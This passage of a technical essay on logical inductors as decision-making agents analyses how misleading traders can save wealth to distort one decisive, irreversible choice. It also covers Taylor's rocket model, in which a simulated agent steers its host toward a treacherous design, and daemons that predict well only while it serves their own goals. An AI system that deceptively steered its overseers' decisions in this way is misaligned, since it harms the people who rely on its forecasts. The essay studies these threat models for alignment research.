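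Recent papers still describe the general problem as open. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) says it is hard to make real decisions with anything like a prediction market, and cites Othman and Sandholm's result as an example. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies how to judge a decision maker when nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. It describes such judgements as difficult and sometimes impossible, and analyses a special case in which an adviser proposes alternatives to the decision maker's course of action.

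### Exploration can be disastrous

Garrabrant acknowledges that an agent that makes many decisions and takes a bad action with probability $\varepsilon$ each time may eventually do something catastrophic. *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 forum post that argues against exploration steps, gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own program with random data.

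At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the trader with 3 dollars needed about 300 choices to go broke. If each of those choices also included a fatal option that the agent explored at the same rate, the agent would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. This kind of exploration tests low forecasts whether they are accurate warnings or were caused by a misleading trader.

The problem also arises outside logical induction. The forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a result from joint work with Marcus Hutter. An agent that explores enough to guarantee strong long-run performance also explores enough to get itself killed in any environment that is even minimally difficult and dangerous. The post recommends having a person or another trusted party explore instead.

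*Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent explore only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. The post notes that the usual setting for logical inductor agents can't represent this risk fully. Each round has a separate utility, which leaves out losses that carry over to later rounds. Even in a setting that included those losses, the agent would have to forecast whether an action is a trap. If that forecast is a market price, a rich trader can distort it too. The post mentions a similar failure in AIXI, an idealised agent based on the universal prior. If AIXI's starting assumptions give enough weight to an environment that punishes every deviation from some fixed behaviour, it never deviates and so never learns that the punishment doesn't exist.

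### An explored action can have different results

Suppose exploration is harmless and every forecast is accurate. The agent can still learn the wrong lesson, because taking an action at random may have different consequences from taking it predictably. Garrabrant demonstrates this by changing the agent's utility to

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}.$$

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it gets a much larger reward if the market predicts that it will take the 5. Garrabrant compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a small sum.

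Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and suppose the agent at first takes the 5 on nearly every day. The price of "the agent takes the 5" is then about 0.99, so the agent's utility on an ordinary day is $(5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104$. When it explores the 10, the price is the same because the market can't predict which days are for exploration, so its utility is $(10 + 99)/1000 = 0.109$. The market learns that utility is slightly higher on days when the agent takes the 10, and the agent switches to the 10.

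As the market adjusts to the new behaviour, the price of "the agent takes the 5" drops to about 0.01. The utility of taking the 10 falls to 0.011. If the agent now explores the 5, it gets only 0.006, so it keeps taking the 10.

| Usual action | Price of "takes the 5" | Utility of the 5 | Utility of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

On any single day, taking the 10 is better by 0.005, but an agent that reliably took the 5 would get more than nine times as much. Exploration compares the two utilities within a row, while the large gain comes from moving between rows. No trader has misled anyone, and all the conditional bets settle correctly.

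*Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 forum post, considers making exploration easy to predict, so that the agent learns what happens when others expect its action. But if the market can predict the action, its forecasts for the other actions become unreliable again. A misleading trader could then be accurate on exploration days and lie on the rest. The post also suggests that the agent could choose its actions using prices from an earlier stage of the market. Exploration would then be unpredictable at that stage but predictable to others who have computed for longer. The agent would be relying on less informed prices, and the post leaves open how early they can be for the agent to still choose sensibly.

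Exploration can even reward the trader that keeps an agent from a good action. *Musings on Exploration* discusses a problem called Troll Bridge, in which staying on one side of a bridge is worth 0.5 and crossing safely is worth 1. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of 0, exactly when the agent crosses as an exploration step. If a rich trader holds the forecast for crossing near 0 from the start, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up each time. The trader wins those bets, although the agent could have crossed safely on any day by choosing to cross. *Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because the troll punishes random experiments, but argues that nearly every method of exploration has a similar weakness.

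### Exploration that fades away

With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the agent makes deliberate mistakes at the same rate forever. *Density Zero Exploration* examines whether that rate could fall to zero while a misleading trader still goes broke.

The exploration rate must not fall too quickly. If the agent explores with probability $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, the expected total number of explorations is at most 1, and the trader with 3 dollars will probably never run out of money. A rate of $1/n$ looks better, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ grows without limit. If the trader starts on day 100, the expected number of explorations reaches 3 by about day 2,000.

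But the trader can choose when to mislead the agent. Suppose the important choices fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the trader misleads the agent only on those days. The exploration rates on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. If the explorations are independent, there is a 29 percent chance that none happens on an important day.

A rich trader can do even better by controlling the price that triggers exploration. A comment on *What Would I Do?* describes a market in which one trader with almost all the money holds the forecast for going left at zero on a sparse set of days. Another trader holds the price of "the agent goes left" slightly above the exploration threshold, so the agent never explores on those days. The thresholds on those days have a finite sum, so the second trader loses only a limited amount.

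The repair in *Density Zero Exploration* is to explore enough on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. It gives each such set $X$ a positive weight $p(X)$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the agent explores on day $n$ with probability

$$\sum_X p(X)\, X_n,$$

where $X_n$ is $1/k$ if day $n$ is the $k$-th day in $X$, and 0 if the day isn't in $X$. The total rate still falls to zero. But on the days in any one set, the rates add up to at least $p(X)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots)$, which is infinite. A fast trader can't select its days in any other way, so it can't escape exploration by being selective.

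The protection can take an extremely long time to work. Suppose the powers of 2 have a weight of 1/1000 and no other set adds much exploration on those days. The expected number of explorations reaches three only after more than $10^{1300}$ important choices, because $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/k$ must reach 3,000.

Slow feedback causes a further difficulty, which *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* described in 2018. The natural proof that exploration never stops uses a trader that keeps selling "the agent explores today". If exploration did stop, this trader would seem to make unlimited money. But if the deductive process is slow to publish what the agent did, the seller's possible debts can grow without limit, as with the earlier trader that had to wait until day $4n$ to sell the shares it bought on day $n$. That trader could wait for its money and still profit, but this one may collect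 too little if it waits. With the same delay and an exploration rate of $1/n$, a seller that sells one share at a time and waits for each sale to settle before making the next collects at most $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \cdots = 4/3$ dollars in total.

A later update to the post withdraws most of the concern. The update requires only an easily computed set of days on which each result arrives in time for the next day in the set. The repaired schedule also explores infinitely often, in expectation, on those days. A seller that trades only on those days can therefore wait for each result before trading again and still collect unlimited money if exploration stops.

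Even a perfect schedule would not make exploration safe. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that if some action destroys all value forever, the agent must never take it, which contradicts the requirement to try every action infinitely often. Garrabrant agreed in his 2020 talk that the exploration clause is "pretty awful", but he knew of nothing better for dealing with spurious counterfactuals.

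### Choices that come only once

Exploration works against a misleading trader by making it lose money over many similar choices. But if a choice comes only once, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ follows the misleading forecast with probability 0.99. The trader's expected loss is 1 cent per dollar staked, and its opponents have had no earlier chance to win its money.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent could learn about a single choice from simpler versions of itself. An agent with a very large brain could simulate one with a slightly smaller brain facing the same problem, and see what happens when the smaller one explores. Other agents would then do most of the exploring, and only a few of them would come to harm. This helps with the five-and-ten problem, where the payoffs are the same for every agent, but it gives less protection against a trader that bets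 accurately on all the simpler agents and misleads only the last one.

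## Can a trader save its wealth and spend it on one decisive choice?

Exploration defeats a misleading trader by making some of its false bets settle, so it loses money. But a trader willing to go broke could bet accurately for years to build up its wealth, then stake everything on a false forecast about the one choice that matters. The bet would settle and bankrupt the trader only after the agent had acted on the forecast.

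Saving wealth for one choice works only if that choice is decisive, meaning that its consequences are large and later, better choices can't undo them. The logical induction criterion allows a trader to do this once, but not over and over.

### Errors that must come to an end

Suppose a fast program writes out one sentence for each day, and every sentence is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in a result they call Provability Induction, that the price of each day's sentence on that day converges to 1 dollar as the days go on. If every sentence is refutable, the prices converge to 0.

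Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence for day $n$ states that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. The deductive process can prove each sentence only by running the program, which may take until long after day $n$. A logical inductor still learns to price the sentence near 1 dollar by day $n$. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

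The proof uses a trader that waits for a day when that day's sentence costs less than, say, 90 cents, and then buys one share. It holds the share until the deductive process has proved the sentence, collects a dollar, and starts again. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it gains at least 10 cents each time. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market.

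The theorem also limits how often a trader can mislead the market. Suppose a trader raises the price of a refutable sentence on each of certain days that its program picks in advance. Because the trader is efficiently computable, a fast program can list those sentences by day, with "1+1=3" filling the other days. Every sentence on the list is refutable, so the price of the day's sentence converges to 0 as the days go on. The trader can therefore push that price above 25 cents on only finitely many days.

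Many forecasts concern sentences that are sometimes true and sometimes false. Here the relevant theorem is Unbiasedness From Feedback. Let $\phi_i$ be the sentence for day $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let $w_i$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that picks out the days of interest. A fast program must be able to compute the weights, possibly from the market's prices, and they must add up to infinity. The theorem states that

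$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - t_i\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} \;\to\; 0,$$

so the average error on the chosen days disappears in the long run. The theorem requires feedback, which means that a fast program can find out how each chosen sentence turned out before the next one comes up.

Without feedback, the guarantee is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of pi that nobody can predict. The sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents, but the average price looks far too low after a long run of true sentences and far too high after the next false cluster. For lists like this, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to near zero.

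### Errors that may remain

Both theorems describe infinite lists, which a single choice hardly affects. If a price is wrong by a full dollar on the 1,000th chosen day and right on all the others, the average error through that day is a tenth of a cent, and it shrinks after that.

The theorems also set no deadline for learning. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market learns a list of sentences "in a timely manner" if, for every margin of error, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin. They note that day N may come very late.

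The patient trader, which waits for each purchase to pay out before buying again, can profit very slowly. Suppose the deductive process proves the sentence for day $n$ on day $2^n$. The trader can buy on day 1, collect on day 2 and buy again, and then do the same on days 4, 16 and 65,536. By day 65,536 it has completed four purchases and may have gained only 40 cents, even if the market has made the same mistake every day. The next sentence it buys won't be proved until day $2^{65{,}536}$. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose this trader to keep the proof simple and that a cleverer one would profit faster. But the criterion doesn't determine how much faster.

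Another theorem, Closure under Finite Perturbations, which we used earlier to misprice "1+1=2" for a million days, rules out any guarantee about prices on a particular day. In the paper's example, someone sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day, and the market is still a logical inductor.

To prove this, we assume that some trader exploits the altered market. We then copy the trader, but wherever its program looks up a price from an altered day, we write in the altered price as a fixed number. Without this step, a trader that bought as many shares each day as the day-1 price of some sentence would trade differently forever if that price changed. With it, the copy places the same orders in the original market as the first trader does in the altered one. After the last altered day, it also pays the same prices, so the gap between their net worths stays below some fixed amount. Since the first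 trader's gains are unlimited, the copy's are too. The copy would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

A market that satisfies the logical induction criterion would still satisfy it if someone replaced all of its prices on a single day. The criterion alone therefore can't guarantee anything about the prices an agent reads on the day it makes a particular choice.

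An agent might try to wait until the prices are reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how fast a market runs and how fast its prices converge, but leave its size as an open problem. As mentioned earlier, they prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a time after which its price stays within a given margin of 1 dollar.

If a program could compute these deadlines, it could also decide which sentences are theorems. Given a sentence, it would search for a proof while also looking for a day past one of the deadlines on which the price was still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1 dollar and so misses some deadline, and the second search succeeds. No program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines. An agent that relies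 on an arbitrary theorem's price therefore has no general way to work out how long to wait.

### Two traders that bet alike

These theorems show that a logical inductor may have a wrong price on the decisive day. To see how a trader could cause one, suppose two traders run the same good forecasting program until a day that a fast program can recognise. On that day, one bets accurately as usual and the other bets the opposite way.

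Suppose the misleading trader is number 5 on LIA's list, the accurate one is number 7, and neither trades before day 7. They start with 6.25 cents and about 1.56 cents, a ratio of 4 to 1. They submit the same orders until the decisive day, so Budgeter treats them alike, and matching copies of the two traders gain the same amount before weighting. The ratio therefore stays at 4 to 1 in every plausible world until that day, however much money they make. The wealth ratio between Kelly bettors with the same beliefs also stays constant, because each round multiplies their wealth by the same factor.

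Suppose that by the decisive day these two traders hold all the money in a market of Kelly bettors. The accurate trader gives an event a probability of 0.9, and the misleading one bets as if the probability were 0. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the two:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.18.$$

The misleading trader has lowered the price from 90 cents to 18 cents, which is 80 percent of the way to the false claim. If the event happens, as it does nine times in ten, the misleading trader loses everything and the accurate one ends up with all the money, so the next day's price is accurate again.

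These two traders have the same record of settled bets until the day they differ, so comparing their results before then gives no reason to trust one more than the other.

The misleading trader also loses no money by waiting, and usually gets richer. Suppose the two traders start with only 0.1 percent of the money between them, and everyone else's combined forecast has an average log loss per round 0.01 higher than the pair's. After 1,000 rounds, the pair's wealth relative to the others has grown by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. The pair then holds 96 percent of all the money, including 77 percent held by the misleading trader.

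In a comment on *Two Major Obstacles*, Sam Eisenstat raised the same worry about programs in the universal prior. To do this in LIA, the trader only needs a program that changes its bets on one day, and it doesn't need to plan.

### Dollars lost and utility lost

By the limit derived earlier for Kelly bettors, a trader with 80 percent of the money can add at most $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$ to the market's total log loss. In the example, when the event happens, the market's log loss is $\ln(1/0.18) = 1.71$ and the accurate trader's is $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$. The difference before rounding is $\ln 5 = 1.61$, so the misleading trader reaches the limit in a single day.

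The limit gives every forecast the same weight, whether the agent uses it to choose a lunch or to make a decision that affects everyone for centuries. Suppose an agent can either keep a reservoir that could water a valley for another 900 harvests or drain it permanently. Let utility be the fraction of the 900 harvests that succeed. The accurate forecasts of utility are 0.9 for keeping the reservoir and 0 for draining it.

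The misleading trader, with 80 percent of the money, bets as if keeping the reservoir would give a utility of 0 and draining it a utility of 1. The forecast for keeping it drops to 0.18, and the forecast for draining it rises to 0.8. The same money can cover both bets because the agent takes only one action and the bet on the other is void. The agent drains the reservoir, and the valley loses 810 harvests. The trader loses its bet on draining and goes broke, which in LIA costs it less than 3 dollars.

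A poorer trader can reverse only a closer choice. Suppose accurate traders hold the rest of the money, and they forecast a utility of $r_1$ for the better action and $r_2$ for the worse one. A trader with a share $w$ can lower the first forecast to $(1-w)\,r_1$ and raise the second to $(1-w)\,r_2 + w$. The worse action then has the higher forecast if

$$r_1 - r_2 < \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The left side is the expected utility the agent loses by choosing wrongly. The table shows the limit on that loss for traders of different wealth.

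| Trader's share of the money | Largest gap it can reverse | Harvests lost, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 | 9 |
| 10 percent | 0.11 | 100 |
| 20 percent | 0.25 | 225 |
| 33 percent | 0.50 | 450 |
| 50 percent or more | any gap below 1 | up to 900 |

The middle column depends only on the trader's share, so the market offers some protection against poor traders. But the last column grows with the stakes. If the reservoir could water nine million harvests, a trader with 1 percent of the money could make the valley lose 90,000 of them, while its own loss would not change.

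The usual setting for logical inductor agents hides the problem because each choice has its own utility between 0 and 1. Draining the reservoir would then count as one bad choice, which would lower the average utility over a million choices by at most a millionth.

### Where the errors can fall

The limit on the number of wrong prices has the same gap. Among Kelly bettors, if an accurate trader starts with a share $h$ of the money, the expected number of prices that are off by $d$ or more is at most $\ln(1/h)/(2d^2)$. Take $h = 2^{-12}$, so that the accurate trader starts with one part in 4,096, and count errors of 25 cents or more:

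$$\frac{\ln 4096}{2 \times 0.25^2} = \frac{8.32}{0.125} \approx 66.5.$$

The market therefore makes at most about 66 such errors on average, however many forecasts it produces. That is an excellent record for an agent that makes a million choices, each based on one forecast. If one of those choices is decisive and the errors are distributed at random, the chance that an error affects it is at most about 1 in 15,000.

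But the errors need not fall at random. The derivation adds up the losses from all the rounds, and their order doesn't affect the total. The 66 errors could all come at the start, while the accurate trader is still poor, or fall on the 66 choices with the highest stakes.

Different traders cause errors at different times. A trader that is always wrong loses its money early, so the errors it causes come early. A trader that is wrong only on one recognisable day keeps its money until then and causes its error on that day, even if it is the last of the million days.

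To bring the expected number of 25-cent errors below one, the formula requires $\ln(1/h) < 0.125$, so the accurate trader's starting share of the money, $h$, must be above 88 percent. For 10-cent errors, it must be above 98 percent. The formula gives only an upper bound on errors, so a smaller share may be enough in practice. But we would have to know in advance which trader was accurate to give it such a large share, and then we would have little need for the market.

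### What the trader needs

The strategy works only if the trader's program can recognise the decisive day in time. If the agent's schedule is fixed in advance, the program can simply include the date. Otherwise, it could look for some sign of the choice, such as the first sentence about draining the reservoir. Without a date or a sign, the trader would have to guess. If it picked one of a million days at random, it would almost certainly waste its money on a trivial choice.

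The trader must also have enough wealth to reverse the choice. The table above gives the share it needs when the remaining money belongs to accurate traders who bet on the question. If few of them bet, it needs much less, because a trader can set a price with almost no money when no one bets against it.

Even rich opponents may have little to bet with on the day. Suppose the misleading trader has 1 dollar and the accurate traders have 1.90 dollars, and everyone stakes all they can. If all the money is free, the misleading trader can hold the price of a false claim at 1/2.90, or about 34 cents. Now suppose 1.70 dollars of its opponents' wealth consists of shares in an unproved sentence. In the plausible worlds where that sentence is false, the opponents have only 20 cents, so Budgeter won't let them risk more than that on an unrelated bet. The price of the false claim can then go up to 1/1.20,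 or about 83 cents. (The opponents could reply with bets that lose only in the worlds where their shares pay, but only if their programs include that technique.)

The misleading trader also needs money that isn't tied up in bets. It and its accurate twin would otherwise make the same bets until the decisive day and have the same proportion of their wealth tied up. To gain an advantage, the misleading trader has to sell its open positions a few days early. It may lose money if prices are poor, and the two traders no longer match exactly during those days.

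Finally, the agent's choice must be irreversible. If the valley could refill the reservoir within a year, the agent would read accurate prices the next day and start refilling, so the misleading trader would have spent all its wealth to destroy one harvest.

### Would accurate twins be enough?

Every misleading trader on LIA's list has an accurate twin that makes the same bets except for the last one, where the twin can oppose the false bet. The twin's wealth stays in a fixed ratio to the misleading trader's, so whether it has enough to counter that bet depends on the order of the list.

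The order in which traders are listed can greatly favor the accurate trader. A misleading trader's program seems to need an extra instruction, which makes it longer than its twin's. If the list puts shorter programs first, longer ones come much later, because the number of possible programs roughly doubles with each added bit. If the accurate trader is number 1,000 and the misleading one is number 2,000, the accurate trader starts with $2^{1000}$ times as much money and keeps that advantage until the decisive day.

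Sometimes, however, the misleading program is the shorter one. The sentence "$n^2 + n + 41$ is prime" is true for every $n$ from 1 to 39 but false for $n = 40$, where the number is 1,681, or 41 times 41. A trader that buys the day's sentence every day has a shorter program than one that makes an exception on day 40, so it comes earlier on a list ordered by length and is richer when the exception arrives. In this case, any trader that tests for small factors would bet against the day-40 sentence. But if the truth takes a very long time to compute, there may be no such trader, and a decisive choice can easily be the first exception to a pattern.

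An accurate trader can have many misleading twins, each of which bets falsely on a different day, but they can't all be rich. Suppose the twins together start with 4 times the accurate trader's wealth. To hold a fifth of the money on the day it bets falsely, a twin must have started with at least a quarter of the accurate trader's wealth, because the accurate trader holds some or all of the rest. At most 16 twins can have started with that much, so on all but at most 16 days, the twin that bets falsely holds less than a fifth of the money.

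This protects most days, but the decisive day may be one of the 16. A program that refers to the first day on which the agent could drain the reservoir may be much shorter than one that has to contain the number 583,201, and so may come earlier on the list. The days that matter most to an agent are often easy to describe, so they are more likely than ordinary days to have a rich misleading twin.

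### Would repetition be enough?

If the agent faced the reservoir choice many times, each trader that misled it would go broke, and the number of errors would stay within the limit derived above. People could try to create this repetition by having the agent make practice choices in simulated valleys, while traders bet on each one.

Practice removes traders that are wrong about reservoirs in general. But a trader that is wrong only about the real one survives every practice round and wins money from the traders that fail. Practice would catch this trader only if no fast program with enough money to matter could distinguish the practice choices from the real one. Otherwise, the trader's program can treat the real choice as the first of its kind. Unbiasedness From Feedback doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only in the long run and the real choice happens on a single day.

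### Low-stakes choices

The best answer to the problem may be to use the market only where a few mistakes don't matter. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a similar restriction in the post *low stakes alignment*. He proposes solving alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) first for low-stakes decisions. He thinks this separates the problem of finding a good objective for an AI system from the problem of making sure the system pursues it robustly.

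*low vs high stakes alignment*, a short web page that builds on Christiano's distinction, makes the idea more precise. It considers a system that people keep retraining on recent data, and it bounds the utility lost if the system takes any single action once and behaves well ever after. This loss matches the definition of a decisive choice used here because it counts only the harm that later good choices can't repair, so no choice is decisive in a low-stakes setting.

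In such a setting, a limit on the number of errors also limits the total harm. If no wrong choice can do more than $c$ harm, the 66 errors allowed above do at most about $66c$ in total. Over a million choices, that is less than $0.0001c$ per choice, whichever choices are wrong. A trader would therefore gain too little from saving its wealth for years to justify the wait.

This reply is sound for low-stakes decisions, but a misleading trader is dangerous because some decisions have high stakes. Christiano presents low stakes as a special case to study, so his argument doesn't imply that real decisions have low stakes. An agent that relied on it would need to know that a choice was low-stakes before making it. If the agent judged this from a market price, a rich trader could make draining the reservoir look low-stakes by distorting that one price.

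Slow settlement also weakens the limit, even if every choice is low-stakes. Suppose the agent makes 100 choices before any of the bets on them settle. A misleading trader with 80 cents could bet 0.8 cents on a false claim about each choice. If its opponents also spread their 20 cents evenly, they have 0.2 cents for each. The ratio is still 4 to 1 on every choice, so the trader can hold the price of 100 false claims at 80 cents with the money it would have spent on one.

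The retrained system in *low vs high stakes alignment* has a similar delay, since it learns only from data that is at least one to three months old. If an agent made 1,000 choices a day and its bets took three months to settle, a trader could mislead it roughly 90,000 times before losing any money. The stakes would count as low only if the agent could withstand all 90,000 mistakes.

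## Can a trader steer a decision while making only winning bets?

A trader that saves its wealth for one decisive choice still goes broke when its last bet settles. A trader can avoid that loss by betting only on true sentences and skipping those that would have changed the agent's choice. It can also bet on a sentence that the bet itself makes true. Neither strategy loses money, so a limit on losses doesn't prevent either.

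### The rocket model

Jessica Taylor's forum post on daemons and ideal agents contains a small model of selective truth. Agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. A can either design the rocket itself or simulate another agent, B, and use B's answer. In Taylor's informal version, B is an alien civilisation that might design a rocket that reaches Neptune and also carries robots that pursue B's aims.

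In the formal version, a design $r$ is a string of bits. Its success $s(r)$ and its treachery $t(r)$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and the two agents' utilities are

$$U_A = s(r) - 0.1\,t(r), \qquad U_B = s(r) + 0.1\,t(r).$$

Both agents care mainly about success, but A slightly prefers a harmless rocket and B slightly prefers a treacherous one.

Whether a design succeeds depends on a hash function, which turns any string into a scrambled one. To get a particular kind of output, you have to keep trying inputs until one works. A design succeeds completely if its hash starts with 100 zeros and fails completely otherwise. It is treacherous if the first bit of the design itself, not of its hash, is 1. A starts with no information about which designs work. B has two working designs, a harmless one called $r_0$ and a treacherous one called $r_1$.

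B gets 1 if A builds $r_0$ and 1.1 if A builds $r_1$, so it names only $r_1$. Everything B tells A is true, and A confirms it by computing the hash and finding the 100 zeros. A then builds the rocket $r_1$, for a utility of 0.9. The harmless design $r_0$ would have given A a utility of 1, but finding it takes about $2^{100}$ attempts on average, or 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

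Taylor assumes that both agents use causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. If A could commit in advance to rejecting every design that starts with 1, B would do better to name $r_0$. But once B has named $r_1$, A would lose 0.9 by rejecting it, so A accepts.

If A could see everything B sees, it would ignore B's message and pick $r_0$ itself. Taylor finds it odd for an idealised agent to lack facts that a simulation inside it has, but she notes that a logical inductor isn't an idealised agent. At first, its only access to the logical facts its traders have found is through their "messages", which are their trades.

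### How a trader can be selective

LIA can reproduce the rocket model even if no trader has goals. A trader could search only designs starting with 1 and buy shares of "this design's hash starts with 100 zeros" when it finds one. Finding one takes $2^{100}$ tests on average. If the trader's time limit is $n^{11}$ steps, it has $2^{110}$ steps on day 1,024, which is enough for that many tests at about a thousand steps each.

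If nobody else trades the sentence "$r_1$ succeeds", the trader needs hardly any money to raise its price to nearly a dollar. Nobody has placed an order for "$r_0$ succeeds", so its price is 0. An agent that builds the design with the highest price builds $r_1$, and the trader wins the only bet it made.

A trader that searches designs starting with 0 would undo this influence, and its program is at most as long as the first trader's. A trader can therefore steer a decision through selective truth only if no other trader has the relevant fact. This is most likely if harmful designs are easier to find than harmless ones, or if the trader with the harmless design comes much later on LIA's list.

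In the formal model, A is also protected by being able to read a design's first bit. It therefore accepts the treachery knowingly, and it still does far better than it would have done alone. If treachery did A more harm than success did it good, A would refuse. This safeguard fails if A can't recognise treachery, as with robots hidden in a complicated design. If nobody trades "$r_1$ carries hostile robots", its price is 0, which looks like certainty that the rocket is harmless. The price of "$r_1$ carries no hostile robots" would be 0 too, so an agent that compared the two could at least tell that no trader had bet on the question.

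### Could the market use everything its traders compute?

Taylor suggests looking for an algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs. Then no trader would have a fact that the algorithm as a whole lacked. LIA already runs each trader's program, so the facts are available in principle.

Taylor sees one main way this could be impossible. Simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to find out certain facts, even facts unrelated to those agents, and there might be no way to extract the facts from the simulation directly. She says this would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of any intelligence can have any goals.

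A commenter on the post thinks the facts can probably be extracted, but expects this to conflict with running the market efficiently. In the rocket case, the trader's order mentions one sentence, while its search settled about $2^{100}$ sentences. Another comment gives an example of why one might use an algorithm without understanding it. Solving a problem exactly might take about $2^n$ steps, while a partly understood method gets close in $n^2$ steps, with a small bias of unknown size. For $n = 100$, that is 10,000 steps instead of $2^{100}$.

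A follow-up forum post, *Open question*, considers a similar extraction problem: whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, a program that predicts well only because doing so currently serves its own goals. A daemon spends some of its computation deciding whether to predict well, so intuitively a smaller circuit could skip that step, and the smallest circuit wouldn't be a daemon. However, no efficient procedure can turn the daemon into the smaller circuit if someone has obfuscated it, which means scrambling its program so that nobody can tell how it works. LIA's list includes obfuscated programs, so being able to run a trader doesn't guarantee being able to extract what it has worked out.

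Even a perfect version of Taylor's remedy would reveal only facts that some trader had computed. In her model, B has both designs, so sharing B's facts would give A the harmless one. The trader that searches only designs starting with 1 never finds $r_0$, so the market can't learn $r_0$ from it.

### Sentences that make themselves true

A trader can also profit from a sentence that isn't yet true when the trader places its order. One example is the sentence "my price today is above 50 cents". A price near 1 dollar makes it true and a price near 0 makes it false, so either price is correct.

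Such a sentence can arise without anyone designing it as a puzzle. Suppose 100 agents have savings in the same bank, and all of them read the market's price $p$ for "the bank fails today". An agent that withdraws its savings gets a utility of 0.5. An agent that leaves them in gets 1 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails, so it expects $1-p$. Each agent therefore withdraws exactly when $p$ is above 0.5. If the bank fails exactly when more than half of the agents withdraw, then it fails exactly when $p$ is above 0.5.

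If the price is near 0, everyone leaves their savings in and gets a utility of 1. If it is near a dollar, everyone withdraws and gets only 0.5, even though in both cases the forecast is accurate and each agent makes the best choice given that forecast.

Now suppose that the other traders order $p - 0.5$ shares, like the trend follower in the discussion of MarketMaker. Buying above 50 cents and selling below is a sensible strategy here, because the price decides the outcome. Prices of 0 and 1 dollar both balance the market. A trader that orders 0.51 shares at every price changes the total order to

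$$(p - 0.5) + 0.51 = p + 0.01,$$

which is a purchase at every price from 0 to 1. The market can no longer balance at 0, and MarketMaker has to set a price close to a dollar. By day 20, the price is within about a millionth of a dollar of it. The bank fails, and the trader gets back the 51 cents it paid.

Another trader could keep the bank open just as cheaply by selling 0.51 shares at every price. If both trade, their orders cancel. One trader's order would have to exceed the other's by more than half a share to decide the outcome.

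Pushing the price high enough to make the bank fail is harder when the other traders are confident that it will survive. Suppose they would hold the price at 5 cents and sell 10 more shares for each dollar the price rises. Pushing it to 51 cents then takes 4.6 shares, bought for about 2.35 dollars. The shares pay 4.60 dollars, for a profit of 2.25 dollars. A trader with only 1 dollar could push the price no higher than about 34 cents, so the bank would survive and the trader would lose everything. The trader's wealth on the day still limits its influence, even though a successful push is profitable.

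### Why the criterion doesn't choose

The logical induction criterion permits both outcomes in the long run. To show this, suppose the same question comes up every day and the deductive process publishes each answer by the next day. As in Garrabrant's construction, the market is built like LIA, except that one trader has 2 dollars and the others have less than 1 dollar combined.

Each day, the rich trader stakes nearly all its money on the bank failing. Even if the others stake everything against it, the price is at least about $2/(2+1)$, or 67 cents. The bank fails, so the trader wins, and because it never loses money, the others can never outspend it. Every day's sentence is true, and by Provability Induction the price converges to a dollar.

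If the rich trader instead bets on the bank surviving, then by the same argument the price converges to 0 and the bank stays open. Both markets are logical inductors.

The criterion does rule out some prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem called Introspection, which implies that a logical inductor eventually prices claims about its own prices accurately. If the price of the day's sentence is clearly inside a given range, the claim that it is inside that range will be priced near a dollar. In the bank example, the bank fails exactly when the price is above 50 cents. If the price is clearly above 50 cents, the claim that it is above 50 cents is priced near a dollar, so the price of the bank failing must be near a dollar too. Likewise, a price clearly below 50 cents must be near 0. In the long run, the price is therefore always close to 0, 50 cents or 1 dollar. It can stay close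 to 50 cents only if it is sometimes above and sometimes below. Otherwise every sentence would have the same answer, and by Provability Induction the price would approach 0 or 1 dollar.

### Sentences that work against a trader

The liar-like sentence $\chi$, which is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, has the opposite effect. Garrabrant and colleagues' Paradox Resistance theorem covers such sentences for every threshold. Fix a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1, and let $\chi_n$ be true exactly when $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < q$. Then

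$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) = q.$$

With a threshold of 80 cents, for example, the price converges to 80 cents. The price looks, to any fast trader, 80 percent likely to be just below the threshold and 20 percent likely to be just above it.

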